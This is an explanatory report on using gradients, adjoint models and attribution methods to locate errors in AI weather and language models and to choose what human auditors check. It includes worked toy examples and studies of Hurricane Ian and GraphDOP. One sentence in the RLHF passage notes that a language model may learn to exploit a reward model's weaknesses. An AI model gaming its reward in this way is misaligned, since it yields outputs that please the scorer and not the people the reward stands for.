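# Using gradients to decide where to check large AI models and where to ask for human feedback

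## What it means to locate a model's error

Large AI models, whether they write text or forecast the weather, produce far more output than people can check, so most checking relies on a sample. A *gradient* may help people choose where to check. It lists how fast some number, here usually a measure of the model's error, changes as each input or internal setting of the model changes slightly. Training a neural network largely means computing gradients and adjusting the network accordingly. Researchers also use gradients for diagnosis, and meteorologists were doing so with physical simulations of the atmosphere by the 1990s.

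### Output, reference standard and loss

In this report, a model is a program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, to turn an input into an *output*. The output may be a temperature map for next Tuesday, a paragraph of text, or a probability for each possible next word. To judge whether an output is wrong, people compare it with a *reference standard*, which may be an answer, a measurement or a human judgement. When the output and the reference are both numbers, the *residual* is the output minus the reference value. The *loss* is a single number that measures how far the output is from the reference.

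A very small model shows how these fit together. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and two weights, 3 and 0.5:

$$f = 3a + 0.5b$$

At $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ the output is 4. Suppose the reference value is 5. The residual is then −1, and half the squared residual, a common choice of loss, is 0.5. (The half only makes the later arithmetic tidier.)

Gradient methods need a loss that changes smoothly, such as the squared residual or the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer. A pass-or-fail mark is also a loss, but it has no useful gradient, because a small change to the input usually leaves the mark unchanged and otherwise makes it jump.

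### What a gradient predicts

In the small model, the output rises by 3 for each unit of $a$ and by 0.5 for each unit of $b$. Multiplying the residual by these two rates gives the *input gradient*, (−3, −0.5). The minus signs mean that raising either input reduces the loss, because the output is too low. The sizes mean that the loss is six times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$. With many outputs, a table of such rates, called the Jacobian, replaces the 3 and the 0.5.

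A gradient measures what the error is sensitive to, which may not be what caused it, so the larger gradient entry for $a$ does not show that $a$ is wrong. Suppose the true value of $b$ was 4 and somebody mistyped it as 2. With the right value, the model would have given exactly 5, so the whole error came from $b$.

The gradient is also a local estimate. If $a$ increases by 0.1, the gradient predicts that the loss will fall by 0.3, to 0.2. The output actually becomes 4.3, the residual −0.7 and the loss 0.245, so the loss falls by less than predicted. For a change of 0.01, the prediction is nearly perfect (0.470 against 0.47045). For a change of 1, the gradient predicts a loss of −2.5, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative. The output actually overshoots to 7, and the loss rises to 2.

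This matters because people usually care about changes that aren't tiny. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997), an introduction to the programs that carry gradients backwards through physical simulations, says meteorologists mostly want to know about changes as large as the uncertainty in their measurements. How large a change can be before the estimate becomes unreliable depends on the case, and this limit generally shrinks as the model becomes more nonlinear. Errico still prefers the gradient to the older method of altering the starting weather once and rerunning the forecast, because one altered run shows the effect of only one alteration, and another of similar size in a similar place may have a very different effect. With a single gradient, meteorologists can estimate the effect of any small alteration by multiplying each rate by the corresponding change and adding up the results.

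Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, did this for Hurricane Ian with their own neural weather model, ConvCastNet. They started a forecast from the weather of 23 September 2022, added up the differences between the forecast and the recorded weather in a box around the storm, and computed the gradient of that sum with respect to the starting weather. In the middle atmosphere, the gradient for the west-to-east wind was negative just south of the Caribbean islands and positive north of them, so a slightly stronger wind to the south or a slightly weaker wind to the north would have reduced the error. Perkan and colleagues concluded that the forecast would have improved if the jet stream had started a little further south. As with the mistyped $b$, this doesn't establish that the record had the jet stream in the wrong place, because shifting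 it could instead compensate for a fault in the model.

### How backpropagation computes it

You can find a gradient by brute force by changing one input or weight slightly, rerunning the model to see how the loss changes, and repeating this for each of the others. This takes two extra runs for the small model, but a billion for a model with a billion weights.

*Backpropagation* computes the whole list with one forward pass and one backward pass. In the forward pass, the program computes the two products (3 and 1), adds them (4), subtracts the reference (−1), then squares and halves the result (0.5), storing each value. The backward pass starts at the loss and multiplies rates together using the chain rule of calculus. The loss changes at a rate of −1 per unit of output, and the output changes at a rate of 3 per unit of $a$, so the loss changes at a rate of −1 × 3 = −3 per unit of $a$. By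 the same reasoning, the loss changes at a rate of −0.5 per unit of $b$.

The same pass can also compute rates for the weights. The output changes by 1 (the value of $a$) for each unit of the first weight and by 2 (the value of $b$) for each unit of the second, so the *parameter gradient* is (−1, −2). Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In this example, the loss is more sensitive to $a$ than to $b$, but more sensitive to the weight on $b$ than to the weight on $a$.

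*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that computing a full gradient with the backward method typically takes two to three times as many operations as running the function once, however many inputs the function has. In the paper's timings of a 50-variable formula from physical chemistry, the backward method took about twice as long as the formula itself, and a brute-force method took about 29 times as long. The backward method needs more memory because the program has to keep the intermediate values. It also needs access to the inside of the model, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems.

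### Where reference standards come from

For AI weather models, the reference standard is usually a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, because observations cover the globe unevenly and contain errors. The most widely used is ERA5, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF's *Fact sheet* describes reanalyses as a blend of observations and short-range forecasts rerun for past dates with a modern model, and calls the result "maps without gaps". The physical model makes a short forecast, data assimilation adjusts this forecast towards the observations, and the next forecast starts from the corrected state. According to *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025), ERA5 uses one version of the physical model for the whole record and includes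 observations that arrived too late for forecasters at the time to use. Many AI weather models are both trained on ERA5 and scored against it. An "error" against ERA5 is thus a disagreement with an atmosphere that is partly observed and partly modelled, and ERA5 has mistakes of its own, such as the one documented in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026). In *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), ECMWF says it expects to publish the first data from ERA5's successor only towards the end of 2027.

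Language models often have no answer key, so people supply the standard, mostly by comparing answers. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In their running example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that its information may be out of date, and the annotator prefers that answer. A *reward model* learns from many such choices to score any answer. It is often a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers the first answer: $1/(1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and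 $r_2$ are the scores. If the first answer scores one point higher, this probability is 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice, so in this case it is 0.31 if the person picks the first answer and 1.31 if the person picks the second. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

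Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, while keeping it close to its earlier version because it may otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The reward model makes an error when its scores disagree with people's choices. A low score for the language model's answer is a different kind of error, because it shows disagreement with the reward model, which only approximates those people's choices.

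### Three questions about location

Locating a model's error can mean looking for it in one input, in a set of unchecked outputs, or in the training data, and a different gradient is useful in each case.

A forecaster with one bad forecast and a reanalysis to score it against may want to know which part of the input the error depends on, such as a region or a layer of the atmosphere. For a language model, that part might be certain words in the prompt. The input gradient is directly relevant to this question.

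An auditor, by contrast, has, say, a thousand inputs with the model's outputs (the *pool*) and time for fifty careful checks (the *audit*). She has no reference values for these items yet, because obtaining them is the work of the audit. Without a reference value, she can't compute the residual or the gradient of the loss. She can still compute the rates, but in the small model they are 3 and 0.5 for every item in the pool, so they cannot rank the items. To get a gradient of the loss, she has to plug in a guess for the missing reference, perhaps the model's own most probable answer. The natural candidate for ranking is then the size of the parameter gradient, which varies from item to item but reflects how strongly each item would change the weights in training. In the small model, an item with large values of $a$ and $b$ has a large parameter gradient even when the residual is modest.

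Some methods for this problem don't use gradients. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use a second, often smaller model to predict the correct labels, calculate the loss those predictions imply for each item, and favour items with a high loss.

Someone who wants to repair the model also needs to know which training examples or human comparisons shaped the error. One way to investigate this is to compare two parameter gradients, one for the bad output and one for a training example. If they point the same way, a small training step on that example would also lower the loss on the bad output, and if they point in opposite directions, it would raise it. Estimates of *influence*, meaning how the loss would change if one training example were removed or given more weight, build on such comparisons.

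*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that much the same techniques can trace a model's behaviour to its input, its training data or its internal components. That seems right about the mathematics, but the answer to one question doesn't carry over to another. For example, a convincing map of one forecast's sensitivities is no evidence about which other forecasts in the pool are bad.

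### Two purposes of checking

An auditor also has to decide whether the checks should estimate how often the model will be wrong across all its work, which a buyer may want to know, or find individual failures, which a developer may want to study and fix. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) counts any output that does not match its reference label as a failure, and describes the two aims as complementary but often conflicting.

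Finding a model's failures can conflict badly with estimating its overall success rate. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of picking 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an AI agent must repair reported software faults, using results from 13 agents. One rule had a language model rate each task on several kinds of difficulty, then picked the hardest. It found a median of 53 failures, against 27.4 for a random pick, but its estimate of the agents' overall success rate was off by a median of 25.8 percentage points, against 3.3 for random. The large error follows from the high failure count, because the typical agent fails about 27% of the full benchmark and a sample with 53% failures is therefore off by about 26 points. Another rule, which spread its picks across different categories of task, cut the estimation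 error to 1.8 points but found only 29 failures, barely more than the random pick. None of these rules uses a gradient, but the same arithmetic would apply to one that did.

An auditor can avoid this conflict by drawing items at random, with a higher chance of selecting suspicious ones, and then giving those items less weight in the results to compensate. Berrada and colleagues use an estimator of this type, which is right on average however uneven the chances, provided every item has some chance of selection. Always taking the hardest items breaks that condition because the easy ones can never be selected. In their work on 17 code-classification models, Asgari and colleagues likewise found that methods from statistical sampling did not systematically achieve one aim at the expense of the other.

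A count of failures can make an audit look more useful to the developer than it is. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) cautions that several wrong predictions may come from one fault. Fifty failures with a single cause may give the developer less to work on than five failures with five causes.

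## Which parts of an input the error depends on

A weather forecast has hundreds of thousands of outputs or more, so a map of its error has to combine just as many residuals. Adding one output to the small model is enough to show how this works. Keep $f_1 = 3a + 0.5b$ and add

$$f_2 = a + 2b$$

At $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ the outputs are 4 and 5. If the reference values are 5 and 2, the residuals are −1 and 3, and the loss, half the sum of their squares, is 5.

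A slight increase in $a$ raises both outputs. This improves the first output, which is too low, and worsens the second, which is too high. The net effect on the loss is the sum of each residual times the rate at which its output responds to $a$, which is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The same sum for $b$ is 0.5 × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 5.5. Both outputs depend on $a$, but for small changes the loss doesn't, because the two effects cancel.

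The Jacobian $J$ has a row for each output and a column for each input. The sums above run down its columns, so in matrix notation people swap its rows and columns (this is the *transpose*, $J^{\mathsf T}$) and multiply by the list of residuals $r$:

$$\nabla_x L = J^{\mathsf T} r, \qquad \text{or, for input } j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_j}\, r_k$$

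Backpropagation computes this product directly, without writing out the Jacobian. The Jacobian would have about 400 billion entries for one step of ConvCastNet, the fairly small weather model that Perkan and colleagues used on Hurricane Ian.

### Squared error and absolute error give different maps

Some researchers add up the absolute sizes of the residuals instead of their squares. The gradient then contains only the sign of each residual, +1 or −1:

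$$\nabla_x L = J^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{sgn}(r)$$

With absolute error, the entry for $a$ in the example becomes 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2 and the entry for $b$ becomes 0.5 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 1.5. So $a$ matters more than $b$, and raising $a$ would reduce the absolute error, whereas only $b$ matters with squared error. Both maps are calculated correctly from the same forecast and reference. They differ because squared error gives extra weight to the larger miss, while absolute error counts a unit of improvement equally wherever it occurs.

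If the reference value for the second output were −25 instead of 2, its residual would be 30. The squared-error gradient would change from (0, 5.5) to (27, 59.5), but the absolute-error gradient would stay the same. An absolute-error map therefore reflects the model's sensitivities and the signs of the errors, but not the sizes of the errors. A nearly perfect forecast can have as strong a map as a terrible one, so an auditor can't use the strength of these maps to rank forecasts by accuracy. Tiny residuals, whose signs may be mostly noise, also count as much as huge ones.

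Perkan and colleagues used absolute error. They acknowledge that it may be less suitable where errors are small, because the absolute value has a kink at zero, and they suggest mean squared error as an alternative.

### Sensitivity of an output

Researchers can also take the gradient of an output, or a summary of outputs, without any reference standard. Errico gives the example of a physical model's forecast of a storm that deepened explosively over the 24 hours from 14 February 1982. The gradient was of the average vorticity, or spin of the air, in a box around the storm at the end of the forecast. At the most sensitive points, changing the starting temperature by one degree had about nine times the effect of changing the northward wind by one metre per second. Sensitivity peaked at a pressure of about 650 hPa, a few kilometres up, although simple reasoning about cyclones might have suggested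 looking at the surface or near the top of the troposphere. The forecast placed the storm about 270 km from its true position, but the gradient does not measure that error because its calculation did not use the true position.

To check the map, Errico raised the starting humidity in a large area by one gram per kilogram where the gradient was positive, lowered it by the same amount where the gradient was negative, and reran the full model. The gradient had overestimated the rise in vorticity by 17%. A uniform increase over the same area had only a seventh of the effect, because the effects of regions with positive and negative sensitivity largely cancelled.

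For a single output, the squared-error map is the output map multiplied by the residual, so both highlight the same places. With many outputs they can differ, as the cancellation in $a$ shows. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kleist and Morgan (2005) made several maps for a badly forecast snowstorm on the US East Coast. One was for forecast error, and others were for physical quantities such as circulation in the lower atmosphere and vertical air motion. The error map needs a record of what happened, while the others need only the forecast.

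### From adjoint models to neural forecasters

Meteorologists computed these gradients long before neural weather models were competitive. Zhu and Navon (1998), in *FSU-GSM Forecast Error Sensitivity to Initial Conditions*, trace the method to two 1981 papers in which Cacuci set out a general theory of sensitivity for nonlinear systems. Hall, Cacuci and Schlesinger applied it to a climate model in 1982, and Rabier, Courtier and Talagrand used it in 1992 to study which aspects of the initial weather conditions most affect the formation of a cyclone.

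Their tool was the *adjoint model*. A simulation moves the atmosphere forward in many short steps, and each step has its own Jacobian. The adjoint model starts with the gradient of the loss with respect to the final state, multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian of the last step ("adjoint" here means transpose), then by that of the step before, and so on back to the starting state. With squared error, the gradient at the final state is the forecast error, apart from a constant and any weights. So *Efficient methods for computing observation impact in 4D-Var data assimilation* (Cioaca, Sandu and de Sturler, 2013) describes the calculation as starting the adjoint model from the forecast error and carrying it backwards in time, though only the rates are carried backwards, not the simulated weather.

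Zhu and Navon applied this to the Indian monsoon. In their model's one-day forecast for 8 June 1988, a depression over the northern Bay of Bengal did not develop properly. They squared the differences between the forecast and the recorded weather over the region and computed the gradient with respect to the starting state. The error was most sensitive to the lower atmosphere near 20°N, 90°E, especially its moisture. From the signs of the gradient, they concluded that the starting state was too dry in the two lowest layers there, and they recommended more moisture and wind measurements in that area.

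The gradient alone can't support this inference. Errico had cautioned a year earlier that sensitivity maps alone don't show where the starting state is wrong, although they suggest where to look for errors that would have a big effect. Zhu and Navon had a separate reason to suspect the tropical moisture records, which were known to be unreliable for lack of observations. That makes their diagnosis plausible, but, as with Ian's jet stream, the change could instead have made up for a fault in the model.

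Later work showed how serious this ambiguity is. From 1996, forecasters used adjoint models to search for "key analysis errors", small changes to the starting weather that most reduce the error of a 48-hour forecast. The changes did reduce it. But Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, recount that Isaksen and colleagues found in 2005 that they couldn't be read as unique corrections to the record. Different ways of measuring the error produced markedly different changes with similar improvements, and the changes often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse. A real correction to the starting weather shouldn't do that if the model is any good. (Vonich and Hakim now run a similar search through GraphCast, a neural weather model.)

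Building an adjoint model is also hard work, and Cioaca and colleagues call it error-prone. They used software to generate one for a simplified model of a thin layer of fluid, and it took 3.7 times as long to run as the model itself. The adjoint in Errico's example took only about as long as the forecast. But most adjoint models of that time left out or approximated some of the physics, such as certain heating processes, so their gradients were approximate too.

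Neural forecasters remove most of this labour, because the software that trains them can already backpropagate through every operation. Sensitivity analysis needs very little new code because, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025), a single function call gives the gradient of any one number computed from the output. Machine-learning researchers call the gradient of an output with respect to the input *saliency*. Higgs and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of adjoint sensitivity, and the mathematics is the same. But the gradient of a neural network describes the network, and Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* that it may not describe the physical system, even when the forecasts are accurate.

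### Sharing out a change in error among observations

Weather services also use input gradients to estimate how much each measurement helped or harmed a forecast, a method called *forecast sensitivity-based observation impact* (FSOI). FSOI compares the errors of two forecasts for the same time, one that starts from the state the service expected before the latest observations arrived and one that starts from the state updated with them. It then divides the difference among those observations.

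For a model that takes observations directly as input, write $x_b$ for the expected readings, $x_a$ for the actual ones, and $g_b$ and $g_a$ for the input gradients of the loss at those two starting points. Then

$$L(x_a) - L(x_b) \approx \sum_i (x_{a,i} - x_{b,i}) \cdot \frac{g_{b,i} + g_{a,i}}{2}$$

and the term for observation $i$ is its share. Each share is the surprise in the reading multiplied by the average of two gradients. The average matters because the gradient changes between the two starting points, and a single one would misjudge a step of this size.

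Suppose that, for the original one-output model with its reference value of 5, the service expected $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, but the instruments report 1.2 and 1.6. The output rises from 4 to 4.4, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.18. The gradient is (−3, −0.5) at the expected values and (−1.8, −0.3) at the measured ones, so the average is (−2.4, −0.4). Multiplying each input's change by its average gradient attributes 0.2 × (−2.4) = −0.48 to the reading of $a$ and −0.4 × (−0.4) = +0.16 to the reading of $b$. These add up to −0.32, the full change in the loss.

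Negative shares mean that an observation reduced the error. The reading of $b$ has a positive share, so it increased the error, but it may still be perfectly accurate. Suppose the true values were $a = 1.4$ and $b = 1.6$, for which the model gives exactly 5. Then the reading of $b$ was right, and it lowered the output while the reading of $a$ was too low to compensate. A positive share is therefore only weak evidence that an instrument is inaccurate.

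A conventional forecasting system first puts observations through data assimilation, so working out how much each observation affected the forecast error requires tracing the gradient back through that step as well. For 4D-Var, a common scheme that fits the starting state to observations spread over a time window, Cioaca and colleagues do this by solving a very large system of linear equations, which takes up most of the computing time.

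### Observation impact in GraphDOP

ECMWF's experimental model GraphDOP doesn't need that step, because its inputs are the satellite and ground observations themselves, and it learns to forecast from them without using a reanalysis. In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) trained a version with about 58 million parameters on a limited set of instruments, which let them run the diagnostics on a single graphics processor.

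Laloyaux and colleagues first mapped how sensitive the forecast itself was to its inputs. Hurricane Martin turned into an ordinary but intense storm in November 2022 and reached Ireland on the 8th. For a forecast one day ahead, the predicted air pressure in Ireland was most sensitive to satellite measurements of water vapour slightly to the west, where the storm then was. For forecasts two and three days ahead, the sensitive area lay further west, around the low-pressure systems of those days. They compare this to the way a physical model moves air masses around, but acknowledge that such comparisons are "arguably speculations".

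They then calculated FSOI shares for January and February 2023. Most types of observation reduced the 12-hour error. Two channels of a microwave satellite instrument called ATMS, one sensitive to the surface and the other to humidity, were among the largest contributors to this reduction. Two other ATMS channels increased the error. Both pick up a mixture of surface and atmospheric signals, which may be harder for GraphDOP to separate. The total error wasn't weighted by the number of observations of each type, so types with many observations dominated it. A different weighting could change the ranking.

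Most surface pressure measurements come from Europe and the United States, but the map shows that those from remote places such as the oceans had more impact. A measurement's impact also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. For temperatures about 1.5 km up at weather-balloon stations on the Antarctic coast, the balloons' own temperature readings accounted for about 3% of the improvement one day ahead, compared with 2% for one infrared satellite channel. Four days ahead, the balloons' share had fallen to 0.5% and the satellite channel's had risen to 3%.

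Laloyaux and colleagues found the same problem as in the small model when they looked at real data over northern Canada, where GraphDOP's temperatures were a few tenths of a degree too cold. A station that reported a colder temperature than GraphDOP expected reinforced this bias, so it was more likely to receive a positive share, however accurate its thermometer was. For this reason, they advise caution and suggest withholding the observations that consistently receive positive shares to see whether forecasts improve, but they had not yet done so. Until someone does, the shares remain estimates of what removing or changing an observation would do.

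### ConvCastNet and Hurricane Ian

Perkan and colleagues go further by comparing gradient maps with experiments that replace parts of the forecast with the recorded weather. They study ConvCastNet, a convolutional network with 88 million weights that predicts the weather 12 hours ahead. For longer forecasts, it takes its own output as the next input. It works on a coarse grid, with points three degrees apart (about 330 km at the equator) and 13 levels of the atmosphere. It learned from ERA5, and the researchers kept 2020 to 2022 for testing.

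ConvCastNet forecasts fairly well for such a coarse model. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal stays above 0.6, which forecasters often treat as the limit of usefulness, for 8.5 days. After about 10 days, its typical error for this height is no smaller than that of a forecast of the seasonal average.

The researchers divide each variable by how much it normally varies at that place and height, so that temperature, wind and rain are comparable, and then add up the absolute differences between forecast and ERA5. They argue in an appendix that the gradient would be the same in ordinary units. This seems to hold only where the input and the output have the same normal variability, because the derivation cancels the two variabilities against each other. The choice of units would matter in a map of how wind errors depend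 on ocean temperature.

The Ian forecast started about when the storm formed as a tropical depression in the central Caribbean, and the researchers mapped the error in the box around it after 6, 8, 10 and 12 days. Up to day 8, the errors stayed close to the hurricane, and the sensitivity to the starting west-to-east wind lay mostly in the middle atmosphere over the Caribbean. By days 10 and 12, the predicted track had diverged from the real one, and the sensitive area had spread upstream to the northern and western Pacific, Asia and Europe, but mostly stayed north of the equator. The Caribbean pattern behind the suggested southward shift of the jet stream persisted and grew stronger.

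Some of these results have a good physical explanation. A small early difference in a storm's path grows into a large difference in position, and weather systems at these latitudes mainly affect what lies to their east, so the sensitive area should move west as the forecast gets longer. Hurricane Fiona, which was downstream of Ian, had little effect on the error, which agrees with earlier research on tropical cyclones. The error was far more sensitive to sea surface temperature than to the temperature of land or ice, which makes sense for a storm that draws its energy from warm water.

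The growth in sensitivity shows that the model's outputs in the box respond more strongly to the starting weather as the forecast gets longer. It doesn't measure how bad the forecast became, because the gradient of absolute error ignores the size of the residuals. The 12-day map also describes a forecast beyond the range at which ConvCastNet beats the seasonal average, so even a correct gradient may have little practical use there.

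### Maps averaged over three years

One storm can't show what forecast errors usually depend on, so Perkan and colleagues averaged the maps over the test period for errors in latitude bands around the equator, 30°N and 45°N. They took the absolute value of each gradient before averaging so that positive and negative values wouldn't cancel. The averaged maps therefore show which parts of the input the errors are sensitive to, but not whether raising or lowering the values there would reduce the errors.

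The eight-day error in the band around 45°N was sensitive to the starting west-to-east wind almost only within the Northern Hemisphere. This sensitivity peaked on the eastern sides of Asia and North America, where temperature contrasts are strong and storms tend to develop. Sensitivity to surface temperature was highest over the ocean, where warm currents meet colder water off the same coasts. For four-day forecasts, the sensitive waters lay mostly inside the band or slightly south of it. For eight-day forecasts, they included parts of the Arctic seas and more of the Gulf of Mexico, the eastern Pacific and the South China Sea. Perkan and colleagues suggest observing these regions particularly well. As with the Ian maps, the errors contribute only their signs, so the averages mostly describe how ConvCastNet carries influence from one place to another.

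### Replacing parts of the forecast

The replacement experiments, which meteorologists call relaxation or nudging, don't use gradients. After each 12-hour step, the researchers blended the forecast $X^f$ with the ERA5 value $X^t$:

$$X = \Lambda X^f + (1 - \Lambda) X^t$$

The weight $\Lambda$ is 1 where the model's forecast is kept and 0 where ERA5 replaces it, and it changes smoothly in between. The corrected state becomes the input for the next step. If the forecast improves outside the replaced region, errors inside that region must have been spreading outward. The researchers ran this for many starting dates and tested whether the improvements were statistically significant.

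Replacing the lowest part of the atmosphere, roughly below 850 hPa, had the largest effect. The improvement spread upwards, most strongly over mid-latitude oceans, and reached the stratosphere after about eight days. Replacing the stratosphere improved the forecast below it outside the tropics, but less and with a delay. The size of this effect depended strongly on where the researchers set the boundary. They caution that the stratosphere experiment exaggerates the benefit of a better stratosphere model, because errors from below would still rise into the stratosphere, whereas the experiment removes them at every step.

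Correcting the lowest layer helped in some places but made forecasts of the height of pressure surfaces worse in parts of the tropics, most clearly in a belt from central Africa to the eastern Pacific. This is possibly because errors at different heights had been partly offsetting each other, so removing some exposed the rest.

In the tropical experiment, the researchers replaced everything between about 20°S and 20°N. After eight days, the benefit had spread only 10 to 15 degrees beyond that zone. Forecasts further north and south improved by up to 5% in a few places, but these gains were not statistically significant.

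This agrees with some of the maps and conflicts with another. Errors around 45°N were fairly insensitive to tropical ocean temperatures, as the experiment would suggest. Errors around 30°N were sensitive to starting humidity near the equator, which also fits, because the benefit of replacement reached about 34°N. Errors around 45°N, beyond that reach, should have been less sensitive to equatorial humidity, but the map shows that they weren't. Perkan and colleagues report this in their detailed results, although in their conclusions they cite the same set of maps as evidence that the tropics barely matter at higher latitudes, which they call consistent with the experiment.

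Their explanation is that errors around 45°N may be even more sensitive to the middle latitudes and the polar regions, which could make the tropical influence negligible by comparison. This is possible, since a test for statistical significance might miss a real but small tropical contribution among larger ones.

Other differences between the two methods could produce the same result. The map shows the effect of a standard-sized change in humidity, whatever the size of the errors ConvCastNet actually makes in the tropics. It also leaves out whether each effect is positive or negative, so it can't show whether the effects of tropical errors in different places cancel, as they did when Errico raised humidity uniformly.

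The two methods also intervene at different times. The researchers start ConvCastNet from ERA5 and score it against ERA5, so by that standard its starting state contains no error. The replacement experiment removes errors that the model makes in the tropics after the start, while the map estimates how the forecast would change if the starting state departed from ERA5. Initial equatorial humidity could therefore strongly influence the forecast at 45°N even if the errors that ConvCastNet later makes in the tropics do little damage to it.

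## When a sensitivity map can be trusted

People read three different claims into a sensitivity map. The first is about the model's *response* to a slight change in part of the input, which is what a gradient measures. The second is about *contribution*, or how much of the output that part of the input accounts for. The third and strongest is about a *dependency in the world*, for example that a storm itself, and not only the forecast of it, depends on the moisture in a particular place. A gradient can be a good guide to contributions and real dependencies, but only with further evidence.

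### A flat function with a large contribution

A function of one input is enough to separate response from contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x)$$

This function equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 beyond that. At $x = 2$ it is flat, so the gradient is 0 and a sensitivity map would leave $x$ blank. But moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised $f$ from 0 to 1, and no other input could have caused the increase. Researchers call this flattening *saturation*. Multiplying each gradient by its input, a common way to turn rates into contributions, doesn't help, because 2 × 0 is 0.

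The gradient is right about the response, since lowering $x$ from 2 to 1.9 really does nothing. For the contribution, Sundararajan and colleagues propose *integrated gradients*. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of whatever is under study, such as a black image. The program then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in each input:

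$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole rise. Contributions computed this way always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, but computing them takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations instead of one.

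The FSOI formula for weather observations roughly approximates the same idea by averaging the gradient at only the two ends of the path. Here it would also give 1, but by coincidence. At $x = 4$, the average gradient at the two ends is still 0.5, so the formula gives a contribution of 2. The average over the whole path is 0.25, which gives the correct contribution of 1.

An input's contribution is defined only relative to a baseline. Measured from a baseline of 1, the input $x = 2$ contributes nothing. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues with a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. Changing the baseline produced two different contribution maps, both correct. With a baseline of zero, the contributions explained why the network gave 15.4°C and not 0°C, and they spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics.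 With the average of 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, they explained why 2022 was warmer than that period, and they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans.

Even with an agreed baseline, credit can reasonably be shared out in several ways. Suppose $f$ is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while an older rule from economics gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the preference between these is "somewhat subjective". They argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain conditions, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to this claim, and offer four other sets of conditions that do identify the method uniquely.

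Response and contribution also differ in practice. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation toy model of chaos. With signs taken into account, gradients were almost uncorrelated with scores from gradient-times-input and similar methods (between −0.08 and 0.02). A user who wants contributions therefore can't use a gradient map to approximate them.

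### Accurate forecasts with wrong sensitivities

A sensitivity map can misrepresent dependencies in the world even when the model forecasts well, because the model may have learned the wrong ones. The Lorenz-63 network explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data. Since the system's equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could compare the network's sensitivities with the true ones. The agreement was worst where the forecasts were best. Small errors hardly grow in the calm regions of the system, so a network can forecast accurately there even if its sensitivities are quite wrong.

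Chen and colleagues tested the same point on a system closer to weather, the circulation that develops in a layer of fluid with a hot bottom and a cold top (Rayleigh–Bénard convection). They ran a two-dimensional simulation from 70 random starts, trained four neural networks on 50 of the runs and tested them on the other 20. The networks differed in design but shared the same data, loss and training schedule. Over 100 forecast steps, the average relative error (the size of the error divided by the size of the true fields) stayed below about 0.12 for all four networks and below 0.06 for the best.

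The researchers then took the average temperature in a small target region at step 20 and computed its gradient with respect to the temperatures and velocities at earlier times. The reference map came from an adjoint model of the simulation. They compared the maps using cosine similarity and relative error. Cosine similarity measures whether two maps have the same pattern, regardless of their overall strength. A value of 1 means the same pattern, 0 means unrelated patterns and −1 means opposite patterns. Relative error also counts differences in strength.

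| Network | Rank for forecast accuracy | Mean cosine similarity with the adjoint | Mean relative error of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | nearly 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | nearly 2 |

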